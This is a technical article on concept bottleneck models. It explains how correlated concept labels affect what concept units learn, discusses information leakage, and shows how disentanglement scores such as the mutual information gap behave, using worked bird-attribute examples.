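# Measuring disentanglement and purity in concept bottleneck models when concepts are correlated

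## Concept bottleneck models and what their concept units are supposed to mean

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that bases its answer on properties that people named in advance, called concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the bird has black wings, a hooked beak and so on, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. The part of the network assigned to a concept is that concept's unit, and the unit's output for a given input is its activation.

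The appeal of the design rests on the assumption that the unit labelled "black wings" carries information about black wings and nothing more. Researchers describe versions of this property as disentanglement and purity. A representation is disentangled if different parts of it correspond to different factors of variation, the properties that generate differences between inputs. A unit is pure if it predicts the other concepts only as well as its own concept's annotated label does. The two properties are nearly equivalent when concepts vary independently. But birds with black wings tend to have black tails, so even a perfect detector of black wings predicts black tails fairly well, and a score that counts every such association as a defect will penalise the detector for a correlation that exists in the birds themselves.

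### Two functions, three ways to train them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as $f(g(x))$. The concept encoder $g$ maps an input $x$ to a vector $\hat c$ with one activation per concept, and the label predictor $f$ maps $\hat c$ to the predicted answer $\hat y$. Almost any network can be turned into a concept bottleneck model by resizing a layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept. Training requires triples $(x, c, y)$ of an input, its true concept labels and its true task label. It uses two losses, $L_C$ for concept errors and $L_Y$ for task errors, which Koh and colleagues combine in three ways.

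- Independent training fits $g$ by minimising $L_C(g(x), c)$ and, separately, fits $f$ by minimising $L_Y(f(c), y)$. The label predictor trains on true concept labels, although at test time it receives predicted ones.
- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then freezes it and fits $f$ on its outputs, minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$.

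The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count in joint training. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no concepts, and as $\lambda$ approaches infinity, joint training becomes sequential training.

These choices strongly affect what the units encode. In independent training, $f$ is trained only on true labels, so it cannot learn to use any other information in the activations. Sequential training makes this possible. Joint training also lets the task loss shape $g$, which encourages $g$ to put extra task-relevant information into the activations. On a bird-identification task, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 24.0% for independent, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint training (with $\lambda = 0.01$), against 17.5% for a standard network. Joint training closed most of the gap, but the error rates don't show whether it did so by learning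 better concepts or by encoding extra information.

### What a unit passes on

A hard unit passes on 0 or 1, a soft unit passes on a probability, and a logit unit passes on the unbounded number that the sigmoid function would convert into a probability. Usage varies a little between papers. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), hard CBMs are also trained independently and soft CBMs jointly, but *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) allows soft models to be trained under any of the three regimes.

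A hard model can still account for uncertainty in its concept predictions by sampling several binary concept vectors from the predicted probabilities, running the label predictor on each and averaging the outputs. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares this procedure with feeding in the soft values directly.

The fourth kind of unit is a vector. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that computes two vectors for each concept $i$, $\hat c_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat c_i^-$ for "absent", and uses both to compute a probability $\hat p_i$. The unit then passes on the mixture $\hat p_i \hat c_i^+ + (1-\hat p_i)\hat c_i^-$. A vector has far more room than a single number for information that is not about its concept. It also cannot be measured with scores that require one number per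 concept.

### Interventions and complete concept sets

The main practical argument for a bottleneck is that a person can correct it. In a concept intervention, someone replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time, and the model recomputes its answer. Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 and the concepts are findings such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

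How a predicted concept is replaced with its true value depends on the unit. A hard or soft unit is set to 0 or 1. A logit has no natural value for "true", so Koh and colleagues set it to the 5th or 95th percentile of that unit's activations in training. For a vector unit, one sets $\hat p_i$ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. The network computed that vector from the input, so any other information it contains about the input remains after the correction, whereas correcting a soft unit removes such information.

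Interventions can help only as far as the concepts bear on the answer. A concept set is complete when it contains all the information in the input that the task label depends on. Havasi and colleagues write this as $I(y; x \mid c) = 0$, meaning that once the concept labels are known, the input adds no information about the task label. Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing another. They also define a score, $I(y;c)/I(y;c,x)$, which is 1 for a complete set and 0 for concepts that carry no information about the task label. In their experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat 112 bird attributes as complete for distinguishing 200 species, and use six facial attributes for 256 classes as a clearly incomplete set. Outside benchmarks, most concept sets are probably incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues this in *In Defense of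 Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, on the grounds that annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

### Why concept accuracy is not enough

The obvious check on a unit is concept accuracy, the share of inputs on which it predicts its concept correctly. For a whole model, the figure depends heavily on how accuracy is combined across concepts. Koh and colleagues average over concepts and report about 97% for their joint bird model. Havasi and colleagues count an image as correct only if all 112 concepts are right. Their own joint model with the same $\lambda$ scored 0.1% on that measure, although it classified the species correctly 82.1% of the time.

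Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold the activation falls on, so activations of 0.95 and 1.00 both count as "present". If the model outputs 0.95 for one sort of bird and 1.00 for another, accuracy does not change, but the label predictor can use the difference.

Leakage is information in a concept unit beyond what its concept label carries. Parisini and colleagues distinguish interconcept leakage, where the extra information is about other concepts, from concepts-task leakage, where it is about the task label. They and others also score leakage by comparing bits in the unit with bits in the label. Havasi and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail, so the true labels for "fur" and "tail" cannot separate them. But a jointly trained encoder can make "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs, which lets the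 label predictor separate the animals by comparing the two numbers. Training favours this encoding because it raises the concept loss a little and lowers the task loss a lot.

Two models can easily predict the concepts equally well but differ in what other information their concept units carry. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, trained two CBMs with identical architecture, one with soft units and one with logit units, on a toy problem with three independent concepts. Both reached almost the same concept accuracy and near-perfect task accuracy, but the logit model's activations were correlated with one another although the concepts were not.

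A sharper test is to compare the model with an oracle, a predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) did this for knee x-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck, training one for each of ten concepts. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models' error stayed between 0.44 and 0.50. A unit that encoded only its concept would have given the model at best the same information as the oracle, so the unit was evidently carrying a good deal of other information about arthritis.

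Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs under sequential training. Margeloiu and colleagues had thought this method largely avoided leakage because the encoder never sees the task. Mahinpei and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were therefore always "no" and carried no information about any task. A label predictor trained afterwards on the two soft activations still told odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They argue that leakage requires no incentive in training, because a predicted probability reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance carries some information about what the input looks like.

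Hard units remove this channel. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high task accuracy with soft units, but accuracy near 0.5 with hard units, on datasets whose concepts are uninformative by design. Hard units may not remove all leakage, a question the example below addresses.

### Two concepts, and how to count what they share

Two binary concepts, such as black wings (concept 1) and black tail (concept 2), might each occur in half of all images and be both present or both absent in 80% of them. Then 40% of images have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only black wings, and 10% have only a black tail.

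Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. In bits, it is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, summed over the variable's possible values. A concept present in half the images has 1 bit of entropy, while one present in a tenth of them has 0.47 bits, because guessing that it is absent is usually right.

Mutual information is the drop in one variable's entropy from learning another, and it is zero if and only if the two are independent. Someone who knows concept 1 can guess concept 2 with 80% confidence, which reduces the uncertainty about concept 2 from 1 bit to $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.722$ bits. The labels therefore share $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$ bits. This figure depends only on the labels, so a unit that perfectly matches the concept 1 label will also carry 0.278 bits about concept 2.

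Information in bits is awkward to estimate from continuous activations, so many studies instead use the AUC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the label of concept 1 is the predictor for concept 2, it ranks a positive case above a negative one with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and ties them with probability 0.32, so the AUC is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$.

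The same arithmetic explains another result from Mahinpei and colleagues. Their task has three independent concepts, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are present. A predictor given the true labels of only the first two cannot determine the answer when exactly one of them is present, which happens in half the positive cases and half the negative ones. A random pair of one positive and one negative case is therefore tied a quarter of the time, so the AUC should be $1 - 0.25/2 = 0.875$, which is what they measured. A jointly trained CBM with units for only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each unit predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a pure unit would have given 0.5.

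### Four detectors

Now suppose that four models each have one unit for concept 1 and one for concept 2.

| Detector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Accuracy (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | equals label 1 | equals label 2 | 100%, 100% |
| Hidden-copy | 0.00 or 0.05 if concept 1 is absent, 0.95 or 1.00 if present; the higher value of each pair means concept 2 is present | the same, with the concepts exchanged | 100%, 100% |
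| Substitute | equals label 1 | also equals label 1 | 100%, 80% |
| Biased | 0 or 1; right in 95% of cases where the concepts agree, 80% where they differ | equals label 2 | 92%, 100% |

The hidden-copy detector is a small version of one that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built by hand for five concepts, in which each activation also encodes the states of the other four concepts in narrow bands of values. Concept accuracy does not distinguish the hidden-copy detector from the faithful one, but unit 1 of the hidden-copy detector carries 1 bit of information about concept 2, while the label of concept 1 carries only 0.278 bits.

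Finding that bit takes a probe, a separate model trained to predict a concept label from a unit's activation, and the result depends on the kind of probe. Ranking examples for concept 2 directly by unit 1's activation gives an AUC of 0.96. The AUC is below 1 because the two middle values are in the wrong order, with concept 2 present at 0.05 and absent at 0.95. A logistic regression on this one number can only keep or reverse the order, so it cannot exceed 0.96. A small nonlinear network can learn the four values separately and reaches 1.00.

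The substitute detector fails differently. Its second unit detects concept 1 instead of concept 2, and it reaches 80% accuracy on concept 2 only because the concepts are correlated. Koh and colleagues warn about this kind of case in a footnote, noting that a model that relies on spurious correlations can score well on concepts if the validation set is skewed. The example also counts against the view of Parisini and colleagues that, by definition, hard CBMs cannot leak. Unit 2 is hard, yet it carries 1 bit about concept 1, while the label for concept 2 carries only 0.278 bits. Binary outputs prevent a unit from encoding extra information in the difference between 0.95 and 1.00, but they do not prevent it from detecting a correlated concept instead of its own.

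The biased detector is the least extreme of the four and perhaps the most realistic. Its overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 92\%$, and its mistakes are concentrated on the unusual birds with black wings and a pale tail, or pale wings and a black tail.

### The datasets

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed versions of three datasets used to test the measures, in which the experimenter can set how strongly the concepts depend on one another. Each TabularToy sample is seven numbers computed from three normally distributed variables with adjustable correlation, and the concepts are whether each variable is positive. dSprites contains small greyscale images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, with five binary concepts for shape, scale, rotation and the two coordinates. 3dshapes contains coloured images of a solid object in a room, with six binary concepts for hues,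 scale, shape and orientation.

The fourth dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the dependence is already in the data. Because the annotations are noisy, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote within each species to set its attribute labels, then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. All training photographs of a species therefore have the same 112 concept labels, even when an attribute isn't visible in a particular photograph.

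## How correlated concept labels change what the concept units learn

Concept labels become correlated in several ways, and the differences matter because some correlations will hold for new images and others won't. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) note in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that one factor may cause another, or a common cause may affect both, as age and sex affect foot length and body height.

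In a bird dataset, the common cause is mostly the species. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, design their model on the assumption that the class produces the concepts and the concepts produce the image. If so, the true concepts depend on one another. Yet Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also treat dependence between learned concepts as leakage, and they propose an extra training loss to push the representations apart.

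Choosing which photographs to keep can create a correlation that doesn't exist in nature. Suppose black wings and black tails were independent and each occurred in half of all birds, but a collector threw away every photograph of a bird with neither. The two labels would have a correlation of −0.5 in the remaining photographs. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives a similar example from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which some attributes often occur together in images of men.

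Other correlations follow from how people define the labels. For example, a bird cannot be both small and medium-sized. If every bird has exactly one of $k$ equally common values, any two of the $k$ labels have a correlation of $-1/(k-1)$, which is −1/3 for four values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 112 CUB attributes into 28 groups by body part, an average of four per group. Collecting new photographs cannot remove this kind of correlation, so units that predict all the labels correctly cannot be independent.

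Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, calculated the correlations between concepts in CUB. The strongest positive correlations are between the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a yellow breast and a yellow belly, and the strongest negative ones are between contradictory attributes, such as small and medium size. But most pairs are only weakly correlated. Of the 5,095 pairs they analysed, 4,011 have a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2, and 119 have one above 0.6.

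### One label vector per species

Some of CUB's correlation comes from annotation. A single crowdworker without bird expertise labelled each photograph, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. The majority vote in the original CBM experiments smooths out these disagreements, but it also reduces a frequency to a yes or no.

Giving every photograph the majority label for its species can greatly raise the correlation between two concepts. Suppose the species form two groups, each with half of the photographs. Workers mark black wings in 70% of the photographs of each species in the first group and 30% in the second. They mark black tails at the same rates, and the two marks are independent within each species. The correlation between the marks is then 0.16. After the vote, every photograph in the first group is labeled as having both attributes and every photograph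 in the second as having neither, so the correlation is 1. The vote can also erase a correlation. If the males of a species have black wings and a black tail and the females have neither, the two attributes vary together within the species, but the vote gives males and females identical labels.

Because each species has one set of labels, the training set contains at most 200 different label vectors. A network that recognises the species can therefore predict every concept correctly without using the part of the bird that the concept names. When the tail is out of view, the network generally has to predict the tail concepts from the rest of the image.

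### What correlation does to models trained without labels

Much of the evidence on correlated factors comes from variational autoencoders, which learn without concept labels. Such a network compresses an image into a short vector $z$ and learns to reconstruct the image from it. It also assumes a fixed distribution for $z$, called the prior. The prior is usually factorised, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, so the components of $z$ are independent under it. Researchers hope that each component will then capture a separate factor of variation.

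Träuble and colleagues argue that a disentangled model cannot fit the data perfectly when the factors are correlated. They call a model disentangled only if each component of $z$ encodes exactly one factor. Because the components are independent under the prior, such a model generates images whose factors are also independent. Real images have correlated factors, so the model assigns too much probability to rare combinations and too little to common ones, which keeps its likelihood (the probability it assigns to the data) below the best possible value. Their proposition is that a model can reach the best value if and only if its representation is entangled, assuming that a smooth, invertible map exists from the true factors to the prior.

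The proof concerns continuous factors, but the same calculation works for the two bird concepts. A disentangled model with the right frequency for each concept would generate each of the four combinations 25% of the time, instead of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. This would lower its average log-likelihood by 0.278 bits per image, which is the mutual information between the two labels. The proof also assumes that the factors can be determined from the image. Otherwise, two different distributions of factors could produce the same images and therefore have the same likelihood.

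To find out how much this matters in practice, they trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without any labels. The unlabelled part of the study covered six kinds of variational autoencoder, each with six settings and five random seeds, on five datasets with one correlated pair of factors each. They made a pair of factor values less likely the further it lay from a straight line. With $d=c_1-\alpha c_2$ as the deviation from that line, the probability of the pair is proportional to

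$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\alpha$ matches the ranges of the two factors and $\sigma$ sets how far they may stray from moving together. A small $\sigma$ means a strong correlation. The values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and infinity, the last of which means no correlation.

Their pairwise entanglement score measures how strongly two factors share components of $z$. They trained a classifier built from decision trees to predict each factor from $z$. They then linked factors to components, weighting each link by how heavily the classifier relied on that component to predict that factor, and deleted all links below a threshold. The score is the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected.

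| Correlated pair | Strongest correlation: this pair (median of other pairs) | No correlation: this pair (median of other pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.16 (0.15) |

In the 3dshapes models, one component typically followed size and angle changing together, while another followed deviations from that pattern. The score fell to 0.26 at $\sigma=0.4$ and 0.13 at $\sigma=0.7$, so weak correlation caused little entanglement. The effect was also much smaller on the other two datasets. When Träuble and colleagues computed the links from mutual information instead, the robot-arm pair scored 0.54 under the strongest correlation and 0.49 with no correlation, so most of that entanglement must have had another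 cause.

Träuble and colleagues found that standard disentanglement scores for whole models missed the problem, showing no clear trend as the correlation grew, whether computed on correlated or uncorrelated data. Averaging over all the factors is part of the reason, since only two of the six in 3dshapes were correlated. But it doesn't fully explain the result, because most of the scores still showed little or no trend when computed on the correlated pair alone. Only DCI, which measures how far each component specialises in one factor, tracked the entanglement.

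Träuble and colleagues removed much of the entanglement with a few labels. They found the two entangled components, fitted a linear regression from them to the true values of the two factors, and replaced the components with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. The entangled components therefore already contained the information needed to separate the factors. The correction worked less well for factors with no natural order, such as colour. For these, they used a small neural network and 1,000 labels drawn from uncorrelated combinations, and the score for object colour and viewing angle fell only from 0.25 to 0.20.

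Even indirect supervision helped. The remaining 1,380 models were trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, with no label identifying which one. Many of these models achieved a perfect DCI score despite strong correlation. This held even when the pairs followed the same correlation, which usually made any change in a correlated factor very small.

### Why concept labels change the argument

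A concept bottleneck model has no factorised prior. Its concept loss compares each activation with that concept's own label, and nothing in this comparison rewards independent activations. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best possible activation for concept $j$ is

$$\hat c_j(x)=P(c_j=1\mid x),$$

the probability of the concept given the image. If the image determines the concept, this probability is always 0 or 1 and equals the label. The faithful detector from the bird example therefore has a concept loss of zero whatever the correlation between wings and tails. Its two units are correlated, but only because the labels are. Adding a task loss, as joint training does, can make a different encoder optimal, but that happens with independent concepts as well.

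When an image doesn't show whether a concept is present, the best prediction can depend on correlated concepts. Suppose the tail is out of view in 10% of photographs, at random, and the wings are always visible. In those photographs, the best activation for "black tail" is 0.8 if the wings are black and 0.2 if they aren't, so the activation determines whether the wings are black, which is 1 bit of information. In the others, it carries 0.278 bits about the wings, the same as the label. On average, the unit carries $0.9\times0.278+0.1\times1=0.350$ bits about the wings. This is more than the label carries, so the unit counts as leaking even though no predictor could have a lower concept loss.

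Whether this is a fault depends on what the unit is for. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* observes that people use relationships between concepts when they solve problems, and criticises concept-based models for failing to capture them. An ornithologist who can't see a bird's tail, for example, will also guess what it looks like from the wings. Träuble and colleagues argue for separating the factors, because a representation that does so should keep working when the correlation changes and lets someone vary one factor while holding the other fixed. The second reason is particularly important for a CBM, because an explanation that mentions the tail is misleading if the model only used the wings.

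### When another concept is almost as good

The reassuring result for visible concepts describes the best predictor, which training may not find. At 80% agreement, a unit for concept 2 that has access only to concept 1 does best by outputting 0.8 or 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.722 bits per image. At 98% agreement, the loss is only 0.141 bits, and wings and tail differ in only about 20 of 1,000 training images, so a network that already detects black wings gains very little from also learning about tails.

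If tails are hard to see, the wings may predict the tail label better than the tail itself does. A small network, or one trained on few examples, might recognise only 90% of tails correctly, while the wings predict the tail label 98% of the time. Random labelling errors have a milder effect. If workers mislabel a random 10% of tails, a perfect tail detector disagrees with the labels 10% of the time and a perfect wing detector 11.6% of the time, so the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. But if workers guess unseen tails from the wings, their mistakes make the wing detector look more accurate than it is. If the wings and tail match on every bird in the data, the two detectors fit the labels equally well.

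Raman and colleagues give a bound on the error of a predictor that uses only other concepts. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ rules link them to one it does not know. Each rule has the form "if concept $i$ has value $r$, the unknown concept has value $q$". Each rule is right at least $1-\alpha$ of the time when it applies, and it applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of inputs. Their theorem says that some predictor using only the known concepts has an error of at most

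$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s.$$

They prove it by constructing the predictor. It goes through the rules in order, follows the first one that applies, and predicts "absent" if none does. The term $\alpha$ accounts for rules that give the wrong answer, and $(1-\beta)^s$ accounts for inputs that no rule covers.

The substitute detector, whose second unit detects concept 1, uses two rules: black wings mean a black tail, and pale wings mean a pale tail. Each applies to half the images, so $\beta=0.5$ and $s=2$.

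| Agreement between the concepts | $\alpha$ | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The bound is loose because the proof multiplies probabilities as if the rules applied independently. Here the two rules together cover every image, so the second term should be zero instead of 0.25.

With other dependencies the bound can be too low. For example, three known concepts might be exact copies of one another, each present in half of the images. Suppose the unknown concept is always present when they are, and is present half the time when they are absent. The formula gives $0+0.5^3=12.5\%$, but no predictor can have an error below 25%. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition on the known concepts, which is awkward for a result about correlated data. The basic point still holds for two concepts without any theorem, because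 the substitute's error is the share of images in which the labels disagree.

### How strong the correlation has to be

Training won't necessarily produce an accurate substitute, even if one exists. Heidemann and colleagues tested this with computer-generated images, each containing two to four objects. The concepts were the objects' six possible shapes, and a full dataset had 10,000 images. They trained only the concept encoder, with no task, and varied the correlation between the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a faceted ball) from 0 to 1. They tested every model on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

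Accuracy for the torus did not drop at any correlation. Accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and the drop began at lower correlations with less training data. For concepts present in half of the images, a correlation of 0.9 means 95% agreement, so about 500 of 10,000 images would still show one shape without the other. The 80% agreement in the bird example is a correlation of only 0.6, at which the encoder trained on the full dataset still learned both shapes. Correlation alone is evidently a poor guide to whether a unit will fail, because the number of images that separate the concepts and how easily the network can learn each concept also matter.

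A test set with the same correlation as the training data can hide the failure. Heidemann and colleagues examined a model trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89. It had trouble with icospheres on the uncorrelated images, but its accuracy on the correlated test set did not show this.

They also trained encoders on all 15 pairs of shapes with a correlation of exactly 1, so that the two labels were identical throughout training. Some results on the uncorrelated test images were:

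| Perfectly correlated pair | Accuracy for the first shape | Accuracy for the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |

On balanced, uncorrelated images, a unit that detected only the other shape would be right about half the time, which fits the low values in the torus and cube–cone rows. A unit that responded to either shape would be right about 75% of the time, and the cube–sphere and sphere–cylinder results look closer to that. Training on two correlated concepts can therefore produce two units that each respond to both shapes, or one unit that detects its own shape and another that detects the wrong one. The cone and torus units usually still detected their own shapes, probably because the distinctive features of cones and tori make them easy to learn.

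The correlation sometimes also reduced accuracy for a concept outside the pair. When cube and cone were perfectly correlated, accuracy for cylinders fell to 80.7%, although cylinders had no special correlation with either. Training a separate network for each shape raised that figure by 18.3 percentage points. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, so an encoder that never properly learns cubes lacks some of the features it needs to recognize cylinders.

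Giving more weight in the loss to images with only one of the two shapes also helped. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% for icospheres and, in data where cubes were correlated with cones, from 75.6% to 83.2% for cubes. Each of these datasets had a single correlated pair. In CUB, the same photograph may separate one pair of concepts and reinforce the correlation in another, which makes the weights much harder to choose.

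For real photographs, Heidemann and colleagues compared accuracy on images where two concepts agree with accuracy on images where they differ. This comparison would reveal the biased detector in the bird example, with its accuracies of 95% and 80%. In CUB, accuracy on the disagreeing images fell as the correlation rose, and the pattern reversed for strongly negative correlations. They also tried a dataset of German traffic signs, but only 18 of its 903 concept pairs had enough variety for the comparison.

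One of those 18 pairs shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The digits 1 and 2 on the traffic signs have a correlation of 0.64. On signs with only one of the two digits, the encoder was less accurate for 2 than for 1, which suggests that it had learned 1 better. But when the researchers edited the digits out of some images, removing the 1 had little effect on either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both. They suspect that the encoder also used other correlated features, which a comparison of two concepts cannot detect.

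### New combinations and unlabelled concepts

*SUB* (2025) ran a larger test of bird models, using synthetic images in which one attribute of a species was swapped for another to give combinations absent from their training data. The models reached up to 96.7% accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs, but the best of them, a concept embedding model, detected the new attribute only 45.7% of the time. Human annotators reached 94.0%, so the attributes were visible. Some of the drop may still come from the images being synthetic, since people probably adapt to an unfamiliar visual style better than these networks do.

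On the original CUB photographs the order was reversed, and annotators scored 82.5%, well below the best models. Models would show this pattern if they recognised the species and recalled its attributes, because CUB's labels are assigned by species and the new images break that link.

Researchers have since built datasets that control the correlations directly. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lets experimenters choose the concepts and set the annotation quality, so they can tell whether a failure comes from the data or the architecture. Two other designs address correlations between a labelled concept and an unlabelled property, which a table of concept labels cannot show. In one, *Concept frustration* (2026), a single parameter controls whether the unlabelled concepts reinforce, oppose or are unrelated to the correlations among the labelled ones.

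*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) compares three versions of a dataset with five labelled concepts and a varying number of unlabelled ones. All the concepts are independent in the first version and free to correlate in the second. The third keeps the correlations among labelled concepts and among unlabelled concepts but removes those between the two groups. Any difference between the last two versions must therefore come from the links between labelled and unlabelled concepts. In a CBM, those links let a unit carry task-relevant information that has no unit of its own, even if every pair of labelled concepts appears free of impurity.

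## Mutual information gap, SAP and DCI: scores taken from disentanglement research

Researchers had proposed several scores for disentanglement before the first concept bottleneck models appeared, mostly to compare variational autoencoders. Many of these scores start from a table with a row for each component of the representation and a column for each factor. Each entry measures how informative the component is about the factor. A CBM with one number per unit fits this format because its units are the components and its concept labels are the factors.

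Each unit in a CBM is also supposed to represent a specific concept. The components of an autoencoder have no names, so the scores look for the best component for each factor. If a CBM's "black wings" unit detects tails and its "black tail" unit detects wings, it gets the same score as a CBM whose units detect the concepts they are named after, unless the scores are modified.

These scores aren't designed for vector units, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also object that they treat dependence between concepts as undesirable. This second objection applies much more to some of the scores than to others.

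### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each concept, one takes the information in the most informative unit, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the concept's entropy. The average over $K$ concepts is

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(\hat c_{j_k};c_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(\hat c_j;c_k)}{H(c_k)},$$

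where $j_k$ is the most informative unit for concept $k$. Subtracting the runner-up guards against two problems. Two components might each mix two factors, as when one follows the sum of two coordinates and the other follows their difference. Or two components might both encode the same factor. In either case the runner-up is nearly as informative as the best component, so the gap is small.

With independent labels, the faithful detector has a MIG of 1. In the bird example, the detector's second unit equals label 2, which carries 0.278 bits about concept 1, so the gap for concept 1 is $1-0.278=0.722$. The gap for concept 2 is also 0.722, even though the detector is perfect.

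In this example, 0.722 is the highest MIG that any two-unit model can reach if each concept has a different best unit. Adding the two gaps and regrouping the terms by unit gives

$$\big[I(\hat c_1;c_1)-I(\hat c_1;c_2)\big]+\big[I(\hat c_2;c_2)-I(\hat c_2;c_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is at most $I(\hat c_1;c_1\mid c_2)$, the information unit 1 adds about concept 1 when concept 2 is already known. Knowing concept 2 leaves only 0.722 bits of uncertainty about concept 1, so the bracket cannot exceed that amount. The same holds for the second bracket. A researcher could therefore divide a model's MIG by the MIG of the labels themselves, and the faithful detector would then score 1.

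The condition that the concepts have different best units matters because MIG can also be high when one unit is best for both. Suppose unit 1 reveals both concepts, like unit 1 of the hidden-copy detector, and unit 2 outputs random noise. Unit 1 is then the best unit for both concepts and unit 2 carries no information about either, so MIG is 1, higher than for the faithful detector. *FAVAE* (2019) describes this problem in autoencoders, where strong regularisation can gather all the factor information into one component and make MIG large.

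In a CBM, concept accuracy would reveal the noisy unit. The formula can also use the known pairing by always subtracting from unit $k$'s information about concept $k$. The noisy model's gaps are then 1 and −1, which average to 0, and the model with swapped wing and tail units scores −0.722.

With more than two concepts, a faithful detector's second most informative unit for a given concept is the unit of whichever other concept shares the most information with it. The detector's MIG therefore depends on each concept's strongest association. In CUB, the gap for yellow breast is small if just one other concept, such as yellow belly, is closely associated with it.

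To study dependent factors, Chen and colleagues trained models on synthetic faces that varied only in two pose angles, drawn from four distributions. They found that models were less likely to become disentangled when some poses were more common than others. The lower MIG ceiling probably explains little of this. The angles had 21 and 11 possible values, or about 4.4 and 3.5 bits of entropy, so sharing 0.278 bits would lower the ceiling by only about 0.07. The same amount of shared information would lower it much more in a typical CBM, where concepts are binary and have at most 1 bit of entropy each.

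### Bins and vectors

MIG also depends on how one estimates mutual information from continuous activations. The usual method divides each unit's range into bins and counts the examples in each. With two bins, both units of the hidden-copy detector match the labels exactly, so MIG is 0.722. With 50 bins, the values 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 and 1.00 all fall in different bins, so each unit carries 1 bit about each concept and MIG is 0.

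*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 20 bins, which puts this detector's values of 0.05 and 0.95 exactly on bin boundaries. If boundary values go into the higher bin, 0.00 and 0.05 fall in separate bins but 0.95 and 1.00 share one, and MIG is 0.361. There is no fixed convention for the number of bins, and *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 50 for one dataset and 20 for another.

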